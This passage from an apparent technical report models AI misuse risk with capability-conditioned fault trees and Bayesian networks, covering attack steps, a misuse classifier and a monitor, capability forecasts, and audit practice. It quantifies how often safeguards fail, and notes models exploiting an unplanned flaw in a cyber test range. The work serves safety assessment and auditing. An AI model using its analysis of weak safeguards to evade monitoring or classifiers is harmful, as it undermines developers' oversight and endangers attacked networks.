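| Attempts per year | 10 | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| Each attack step succeeds | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.245 |
| The classifier fails | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| The monitor fails | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.335 |
| Harm per attempt | 0.00002 | 0.00081 | 0.00864 | 0.0016 |
| Harms per year | 0.0002 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.058 |
| Share of the risk | 0.2% | 10% | 90% | |

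At the high capability level, for example, the chance of harm per attempt is 0.6³ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00864, so 40 attempts a year give an expected 0.346 harms. Weighting the yearly figures for the three levels by 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 gives 0.058 expected harms a year.

Multiplying the averages instead gives 18 × 0.245³ × 0.09 × 0.335, or 0.008 harms a year, about a seventh of the correct figure. The monitor's improvement alone would make the result too high, but the three steps, the classifier and the number of attempts together have a larger effect in the opposite direction.

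The analyst should report the yearly figure for each of the three capability levels as well as their average. The average rate of 0.058 means one harm every 17 years, but none of the levels has that rate. A harm occurs about every three years at the high level and about every 60 years at the middle level.

### Why capability doesn't belong under a gate

Adding the basic event "the attacker has a highly capable model" to the AND gate doesn't fix the original mistake, because the other events are still treated as independent of each other. It also makes a highly capable model a requirement, so nobody in the tree can succeed with a weaker one. If the new event has probability 0.15 and the other events keep their average probabilities, the estimate falls from 0.008 to 0.0012.

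Putting capability under an OR gate with each step overstates how often the steps occur together because, like the beta-factor model, it implies that the shared cause always brings about every event. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) gives an example from a satellite antenna in which a shared cause is present with probability 0.108. The cause raises one component's failure probability from 0.019 to 0.187 and another's from 0.013 to 0.143, so both components fail with probability 0.0031. If the analyst put the cause under an OR gate for each component, both would fail whenever it was present, and the calculated probability would be about 35 times too high.

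An analyst can represent capability correctly inside a fault tree by giving each capability level its own branch, with that level's probabilities, and joining the branches with an OR gate. But standard fault trees treat the level events as independent, while only one level can apply at a time. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* notes that mutually exclusive states need a non-standard gate. Adding the branches' probabilities gives the right answer because the branches can't overlap. The combined tree is equivalent to a set of separate trees, one for each level.

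### How many levels to use

Within each level, the analyst still multiplies averages. If capability varies much inside a level, the events in it are still correlated, and the calculation doesn't account for that correlation. The next table shows the same example divided in different ways.

| Levels | Harms per year |
|---|---|
| One level | 0.008 |
| Two: low, and the other two merged | 0.027 |
| Two: high, and the other two merged | 0.054 |
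| Three, as above | 0.058 |
| Four: the high level split in half | 0.083 |

Merging the low and middle capability levels lowers the calculated risk by only 7 per cent, but merging the middle and high levels lowers it by more than half. Fine divisions are therefore most useful among the levels that contribute most of the risk, even if those levels are improbable.

The last row assumes that the high level covers two equally likely kinds of model. With one, attackers make 30 attempts, each step succeeds with probability 0.4, the classifier fails with probability 0.15 and the monitor with 0.25. With the other, the figures are 50, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.15. The averages match those in the original table, but the total rises by 44 per cent. An analyst who has only the averages for a level can't detect this increase, so it helps to ask experts about the weakest and strongest models in that level. The analyst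 can stop splitting levels when another split barely changes the answer.

### Three ways to do the calculation

The simplest approach is to use a set of trees, one for each capability level. The level is then a boundary condition, which the analyst fixes before solving the tree. NUREG/CR-2300, an early NRC guide to reactor risk studies, does this for shared supplies such as electric power. In its example, three safety systems rely on two kinds of power and on cooling water. The supplies can work or fail in 16 sequences, but these have only four different effects on the safety systems. The analyst solves the safety systems' event tree once for each effect and weights the results by probability. Done properly, this gives the same answer as linking everything into one large tree.

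The arithmetic is the same for capability levels, and an analyst can do it with ordinary fault tree software or a spreadsheet.

Software should discard unlikely cut sets separately at each capability level. Brissaud and Oliveira give a similar warning about components whose failure probabilities change over time, because the cut sets that matter may change too. In the example, a cutoff of 0.0001 per attempt would discard the attack at the low level. If the analyst then reused that shortened list at the high level, the analysis would miss the whole risk.

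The number of trees grows quickly if there are other shared causes. Three capability levels, two kinds of target and two levels of propensity would need 12 trees.

*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* explains how to turn any fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each basic event becomes a single node, even if it appears in several places in the tree. Each gate becomes a node whose probability table reproduces AND or OR. The analyst then adds a capability node above the basic events, draws arrows from it to the events whose probabilities rise or fall with capability, and gives each of those events one probability per capability level.

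The paper's model of an industrial controller has a similar node, a power supply that can be working, over-voltage or dead. The supply makes a processor fail with probability 0 when it is working, two-thirds when it is over-voltage and 1 when it is dead. An ordinary fault tree can't represent this link.

A network is also convenient for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. In the worked example, a year with at least one harm would raise the probability of the high level from 15 to 88 per cent. A year without any would lower it only to 11 per cent, because most years pass without a harm even at the high level.

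The main drawback is the extra computation. Shachter and Bertrand (2013) explain in *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams* that an ordinary fault tree is quick to solve because of its strict independence assumptions, and that relaxing them can make the analysis much more complex. This hardly matters if capability is the only shared cause, because fixing the capability level leaves an ordinary tree. Analyzing three levels therefore takes about three times as long as analyzing one.

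An analyst can also misread a network by confusing observing an event with causing it. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) shows this with invented data for a self-driving car's camera. The camera misses fewer objects in bright scenes, mainly because bright scenes tend to have good weather. Brightening the images raises the share of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, while shifting them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

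An analyst could fall into the same confusion when estimating what would happen if a developer switched off the classifier. In the worked example, the correct estimate is 0.32 harms a year, found by setting the classifier's failure probability to 1 at every capability level and leaving everything else unchanged. Of the attempts that get past the classifier, 2.7 per cent end in harm. Applying that rate to all 18 attempts gives 0.48 harms a year, which is too high because the attempts that get past disproportionately involve highly capable models.

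**Continuous integration.** The third approach replaces the levels with a curve for each event and integrates over θ, as in a seismic study. If the example's three levels are at θ = 0, 1 and 2, each unit of θ raises the log-odds of an attack step by about 1.3 and of the classifier's failure by about 0.8. It lowers the log-odds of the monitor's failure by about 0.5 and doubles the number of attempts. With a normal distribution for θ that has the same mean and spread as the three levels, the result is about 0.048 harms a year.

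That is reasonably close to 0.058, but about half of it comes from values of θ above 2, which have a probability of only 3 per cent. The three-level version has no models in that range. Integration avoids the problem of coarse levels, but it makes the answer depend on the shape of the curves where the analyst has no estimates.

Some software makes the integration easier. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* describes a tool that can export a tree's probability as a formula in Python or Matlab code. An analyst can put the capability-conditioned probabilities into that formula and evaluate it at as many values of θ as needed. Gansch and colleagues note that continuous variables need much more data and computing power, so analysts usually divide them into categories or assume a convenient formula for the distribution.

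For most analyses of AI misuse, a set of three to five trees is probably the best choice, because other people can check it by hand. A network is worth the extra work when there are several shared causes or the analyst expects to update the estimate often. Integration makes sense once testers have measured the curves at many capability levels.

### What a test result does to the answer

The high capability level accounts for 90 per cent of the risk, so the most valuable test is one that shows whether a model has reached it. A highly capable model might pass such a test 90 per cent of the time, a middling one 20 per cent and a weak one 2 per cent.

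| Test result | Probability of the high level | Harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.15 | 0.058 |
| Testing rules out the high level | 0 | 0.007 |
| The model fails the imperfect test | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| The model passes the imperfect test | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Testing confirms the high level | 1 | 0.35 |

The answer differs by a factor of about 50 depending on whether a test confirms the high capability level or rules it out. Multiplying averages before any test gave 0.008, which is close to the answer when the high level is ruled out.

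Failing the imperfect test is less reassuring than it looks, because the high capability level, though now only 2 per cent likely, still accounts for just over half the remaining risk. If the testers' tools are so poor that a highly capable model fails half the time, the rate after a failed test is 0.036 harms a year, nearly three times as high.

Even if a developer shows that its own model is below the high level, attackers who can choose another company's model may still have access to one at that level.

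### Residual links and sensitivity

After solving the tree at each level, the analyst can add links that capability doesn't explain. Suppose the classifier and the monitor share some training data, and that at each level this causes a tenth of the failures of the safeguard that fails less often. For safeguards with different failure rates, like these, the NRC guide gives each its own β and requires that both imply the same probability of a shared failure. At the middle level that probability is 0.01, which is 10 per cent of the classifier's failures and 3 per cent of the monitor's. Adding this link at every level raises the total from 0.058 to 0.075.

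The analyst can combine the remaining shared causes into a single event, as Rausand does, instead of listing them all. At the Rancho Seco nuclear plant, a dropped light bulb shorted a circuit and led to a severe disturbance in the reactor. According to the NRC guide, such causes look negligible one at a time, but experience shows they can't be dismissed as a group.

A small overlap in the causes of failure matters most when safeguards rarely fail. In the guide's example, two backup components each fail with probability 0.001. If 0.1 per cent of those failures have a shared cause, the chance that both fail doubles. The same percentage would barely change that chance for two safeguards that each fail 20 per cent of the time.

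The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Harms per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.058 |
| High level has probability 0.05, with the rest moved to low | 0.023 |
| High level has probability 0.25, taken from low | 0.092 |
| Steps at the high level succeed with probability 0.5 | 0.036 |
| Steps at the high level succeed with probability 0.7 | 0.088 |
| Steps at the low level succeed with probability 0.2 | 0.058 |
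| Attempts stay at 18 at every level | 0.029 |
| Monitor fails with probability 0.335 at every level | 0.093 |

Doubling the chance of each step at the low level makes no visible difference, so there is little point in refining that estimate. The probability of the high level and the chance that each step succeeds at that level matter far more. The last row shows that the risk is 60 per cent higher if the monitor doesn't improve with capability, which matters because the evidence that safeguards do improve is weak.

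Changing one input at a time can make the answer look too certain, since several inputs may be wrong together. If the high capability level has probability 0.25 and its steps each succeed with probability 0.7, the total probability is 0.14.

### When a simpler tree is enough

One tree is enough if all attackers use the same model and testers have measured its capability accurately. The earlier formula for small probabilities shows roughly how accurate the measurement must be. With five events that all depend on capability, if a one-standard-deviation error in θ changes each probability by a tenth, multiplying the averages gives an error of about 10 per cent. If it changes each probability by about a third, the answer is too low by a factor of 2.5.

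Multiplying averages is also exact when at most one quantity in each cut set, counting the number of attempts, varies with capability. If only the attempts and one step varied as they do in the example, the product of the averages would be too low by a factor of 1.4. An analyst who wants only a rough figure might accept that error.

A comparison that needs only a ranking may not need capability levels either, provided that each option cuts the risk by the same proportion at every level. The ranking can go wrong if an option works mainly against weak models. Suppose a developer can choose between two improvements to the classifier:

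| Improvement | Classifier fails: low, middle, high | Apparent reduction in risk | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block common requests | 0.01, 0.04, 0.2 | 46% | 6% |
| Improve detection generally | 0.035, 0.07, 0.14 | 30% | 30% |

The "apparent" column comes from multiplying averages, which ranks the wrong option first. Blocking common requests hardly reduces the risk because it has no effect at the level where most of the risk lies.

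A simple tree can also be a sensible first pass. If every event's probability rises with capability or stays flat, multiplying the average probabilities at an AND gate gives a figure no higher than the true one. If the harm would be unacceptable even at that figure, the analyst can recommend action without a better estimate.

### What an auditor should ask to see

The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls on developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define these, and that experts don't agree on what they are. An auditor therefore has no official standard for checking a tree, but can learn a lot from a few documents:

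- **The full table of estimates.** It should give every event at every level, say whether each figure is a measurement, an expert's judgement or a guess, and mark the event as rising, flat or falling. A flat marking needs a reason.
- **The questions put to experts.** These show whether an estimate already assumes that earlier steps succeeded.
- **The basis for the level probabilities.** The auditor needs the test results, their dates, the tools and token limits the testers used, and how the testers treated refusals and cheating.
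- **The share of risk from each level.** If most of it comes from the top level, the auditor should ask for a version that splits that level.
- **The product of the averages.** A large gap between this and the main result shows how much depends on the spread of capability.
- **The sensitivity runs.** These should include runs in which several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

An auditor can also test the software directly on the earlier five-step attack. The correct answer is 0.084, and a program that returns 0.010 is drawing capability separately for each step.

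Some of this material could help an attacker, especially a list of the steps where a safeguard is weakest. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure. A developer could give the auditor the full tree and publish only the definitions of the levels, the risk at each level and the auditor's findings.

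## Estimating harm from the next generation of models

An analyst can use the same fault tree to estimate the harm from a model that nobody has built yet. The analyst forecasts the model's capability level, θ, reads each event's new probability from that event's curve, and solves the tree again.

In the worked example with three attack steps, a classifier and a monitor, the high level was at θ = 2. Suppose the next model is at θ = 3 and every curve keeps the slope it had across the lower levels.

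| | High level, θ = 2 | Next model, θ = 3 | Effect on harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 40 | 80 | × 2 |
| Each of three attack steps succeeds | 0.6 | 0.85 | × 2.8 |
| The classifier fails | 0.2 | 0.36 | × 1.8 |
| The monitor fails | 0.2 | 0.13 | × 0.66 |
| Harms per year | 0.35 | 2.3 | × 6.6 |

Expected harms rise from about one every three years to more than two a year. The monitor gets better, but this offsets only a small part of the increase from the other rows.

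### How fast a chain of steps grows

If a step follows the logistic curve of item response theory, p = σ(a(θ − b)), a small rise in θ increases p at the proportional rate a(1 − p). When probabilities multiply, their proportional rates add, so for a chain of n steps

growth rate = a₁(1 − p₁) + a₂(1 − p₂) + … + aₙ(1 − pₙ).

A step that nearly always succeeds adds almost nothing to the sum, and a step with zero slope adds nothing. A safeguard that improves with capability has a negative slope, so it slows the growth.

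The formula explains why one extra logit raised the success rate of CWE-bench's lower tier of agents by a much larger factor than the top tier's. The lower tier's chance of completing five median steps rose about tenfold, from 0.013 to 0.128, while the top tier's about doubled, from 0.27 to 0.59. With a slope of 1, the growth rate is 5 × (1 − 0.42) = 2.9 for the lower tier, which completes each step with probability 0.42, and 5 × (1 − 0.77) = 1.15 for the top tier, which does so with probability 0.77.

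The growth rate falls as the steps get easier, so an analyst has to follow the curves instead of extending today's rate. Applying the rate of 2.9 across the whole unit would multiply the estimate for the first chain by 18.

The ranking of harms by likelihood can also change as capability rises. A harm that needs only one step, with probability 0.1, is nearly eight times as likely as the five-step chain when each of its steps has probability 0.42. If all the steps have the same slope and θ rises by three units, the chain becomes slightly more likely than the one-step harm, at 0.72 compared with 0.69. A developer that prepares only for the harms that are most likely today could therefore neglect one that will soon be more likely.

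### How an uncertain forecast widens the answer

Suppose the analyst expects θ to rise by one unit but isn't sure, and describes the rise with a normal distribution. For the chain that starts at 0.013, the result depends on the standard deviation as follows:

| Standard deviation of the rise in θ | 90 per cent range for the chain | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 to 0.37 | 0.15 |
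| 1 | 0.0016 to 0.63 | 0.20 |

With a standard deviation of 1, the top of the range is about 400 times the bottom. The average also rises, because a model that beats the forecast raises the chain's probability more than a model that falls short by the same amount lowers it. When the steps are easy, the average falls instead. For the chain that starts at 0.77 per step, a standard deviation of 1 lowers the average from 0.59 to 0.56.

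Uncertainty about the slopes has a similar effect. If θ rises by exactly one unit but the slope could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the first chain ends up between 0.05 and 0.26.

### What the trends give for θ

Epoch AI's index is a convenient starting point because its forecasts have an error range. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put the two rates at about 15 and 8 points a year.

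The newer trend, extended to 1 January 2027, gives a score of 170 for a record-setting model, with a 90 per cent interval from 166 to 176. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, scored 162.5. To use this in a tree, the analyst needs to know how much one index point adds to the log-odds of each step. Suppose it adds 0.1 and Fable 5 completes each of the five steps with probability 0.42. The probability of completing all five then rises from 0.013 to 0.08 by January, and the interval for the score gives a range from 0.04 to 0.23. If a point adds 0.2 instead, the central figure is 0.26, above the top of that range, so the index's error range covers only part of the uncertainty.

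METR's time horizon gives a faster rise, at least for software tasks. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to a step's log-odds. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This change alone raises the forecast for the five-step chain one year ahead from 0.42 to 0.57.

METR updated its measurements again in November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Readings above 16 hours had been unreliable because the earlier set had too few long tasks, and the new set raises that limit by adding far longer ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working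 week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Progress inside a company can be faster than the public trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

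Much of this evidence comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looks only at public models can still make a case that the pace hasn't changed. So a tree for misuse by outsiders can reasonably use the public trend, while a tree for a company's own agents should use the internal one. If each index point adds 0.1 to the log-odds of each step, a gain of 14 points in six months instead of 7 would raise the probability of the five-step chain from 0.013 to 0.23 instead of 0.07.

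Outsiders can't check the internal figure properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that its measure relies on easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the figure could be too low as a forecast if AI takes over more of the research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the use of such benchmarks altogether. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which show much shorter horizons on real work. At 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This matters for a fault tree because an attack on a live network is probably more like messy real work than like a benchmark task.

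### How earlier forecasts fared

Epoch AI's own data contain a good test of trend forecasting. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but the best model scored 162. In February 2025, the top of that line's error range was less than five points above it. The range allowed for scatter around a steady trend, but the trend changed. The current forecast for January 2027 also assumes a steady trend.

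The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also underestimated progress. It spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Two models did, although the mistake in the network's set-up makes this a slightly unfair test of the forecast. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and sees no evidence that progress in cyber capabilities will slow.

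Other forecasters made similar errors. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration at Anthropic. According to the same post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff raised an earlier forecast and guessed that the time horizon on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. The figure reported in November was about a working week, or 40 hours. This suggests the new forecast may have been too high, although the year wasn't over and METR had changed its tasks.

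Observers can disagree even about whether a forecast was too high or too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI speeding up its own development. The blogger thezvi considers the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete. Both could be right, because thezvi compares the pace of progress on benchmarks and Naam compares performance at work.

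Some forecasts have been too high and others too low, so adding a fixed amount to every forecast wouldn't correct them. It is better to give some probability to a change in the trend. An analyst could put 70 per cent on the current rate, 20 per cent on double that rate and 10 per cent on half of it, then solve the tree for each. If those rates are 7, 14 and 3.5 index points in six months, the weighted average for the five-step chain is about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the current rate alone.

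### Forecasts of epidemic risk

Experts can also estimate harm at a given capability level without a fault tree. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how this chance would change if language models reached certain capabilities or if governments and developers adopted certain safeguards.

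The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if models had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

These two figures work like a fault tree with two capability levels. Each covers the whole path to an epidemic, so nobody has to multiply step probabilities and risk wrongly treating the steps as independent. The experts may still have made that error when forming their estimates.

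How to combine the figures depends on what "baseline" means. If 0.3 per cent is the risk without the new capabilities, an analyst who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of reaching them should calculate 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.3, or about 1 per cent. If 0.3 per cent is an overall forecast for 2028, it already allows for the chance of reaching them. That chance can then be at most 20 per cent, because a higher chance multiplied by 1.5 per cent would exceed 0.3 per cent. Group medians follow this rule only roughly. Still, an analyst whose overall forecast was 0.3 per cent and who then learned that models had the capabilities should move to 1.5 per cent, not to an average of the two.

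A conditional forecast also mixes cause with correlation. If models match top virologists, other new tools probably exist too, and those may account for some of the fivefold increase. A developer that withheld one model would therefore not necessarily remove all of the added risk.

### Where extrapolation fails

Suppose a model fails a step in all 20 attempts. Its true chance of success could be anywhere from almost zero to 14 per cent. If the next model raises the log-odds by 2, a 14 per cent chance becomes 55 per cent, while a 0.1 per cent chance becomes only 0.7 per cent. Testers can't tell which case they have if they record only failures. For example, they couldn't have predicted from GPT-5.6 Sol's record on Zero Energy that its successor would finish every completed run. They can learn more by recording how far each attempt got, or by starting some attempts partway through.

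**When every attempt succeeds.** Both Astra models solved Zero Energy on every attempt, so the newer model's improvement has to be measured by cost instead of success rate. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. Once the steps are almost certain to succeed, the fault tree should therefore represent further progress as more attempts. The scale used to measure capability can also reach its limit, as it does in SaferAI's models, whose highest setting is an AI that solves every benchmark task.

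METR found that its results depend more on analysis choices as models approach the limit of its tests. Correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected those of earlier models less. The correction would therefore also change a forecast that uses the slope between old and new models.

A fault tree contains only the routes its builders thought of. AISI hadn't planted a route through Zero Energy, and the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to find one. They also exploited the mistake in the set-up. A tree drawn from the network's design would have had no cut set for this.

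An analyst can add an event for "a route nobody has listed" under the top OR gate and let its probability rise with θ. This probability will be a guess, but leaving the event out amounts to assuming it is zero. The analyst can start from the share of successful attacks in past tests that took a route the testers hadn't foreseen.

AISI ran these tests with safeguards disabled, so the results can help estimate the probabilities of the attack steps but not the chance that a classifier fails. Fitting a curve to past safeguards wouldn't estimate that chance much better, because the curve would mix the effect of capability with how much effort developers made. It is more honest to solve the tree for several cases, such as today's safeguards, planned safeguards and no safeguards.

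Defenders may also respond to the forecast. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to replace internet-facing systems they can't patch or monitor. If many do, the same model will succeed less often than the old curve predicts.

**Skills improve at different rates.** Reinforcement learning has improved models most where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

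Some attack steps have results that are easy to check, such as whether a password works. Others, such as choosing a worthwhile target, depend more on judgement. If the three easily checked steps in a five-step chain gain one unit and the two that depend on judgement gain only 0.2, the chain's probability of success rises from 0.013 to 0.064, about half what it would be if all five gained one unit. An analyst should therefore forecast the two groups separately and allow for the possibility that models' judgement catches up.

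### Before training, before release and after release

Before training a model, a developer can estimate θ only from trends, but it can measure the curves by running each step and each safeguard with several existing models. The resulting range of expected harms will be wide, and is mainly useful for showing which safeguards the developer would need if the model turned out more capable than expected. The developer should write the forecast down before training, because otherwise nobody can score it later.

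Once the model exists, the developer can replace the forecast of θ with test results and test the model's actual safeguards. The developer must still turn those results into a yearly risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for an epidemic started by one person or a very small group, using historical cases, expert estimates and rates from comparable events. It considers what would follow if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points.

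A randomised trial can check whether a model meets a condition like that. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so few people completed the core tasks that the true difference in completion rates could be from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 don't raise completion by 10 points, though the trial's tasks only resemble the real ones. A developer releasing a model in 2027 would need a new trial.

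Testers with poor tools will measure too low a θ, while an easy test environment will make the measured θ too high. Zero Energy had no security team, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, but it doesn't take the test as proof that they can reliably beat a hardened network or a capable security team.

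After release, the developer can compare the tree's predictions with what happens. Counting harms is a slow check because they are rare. If the tree correctly predicts 2.3 harms a year, there is a one-in-three chance of seeing none in the first six months. Counting attempts is more informative because there are more of them. The same tree predicts 40 attempts in six months, so a developer that detects 80 knows quite soon that its estimate was too low.

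This check works only while the attempts pass through the developer's service. The NCSC cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. Attackers who switch to those models will no longer appear in the developer's records, so a fall in detected attempts could mean that attackers have switched models.
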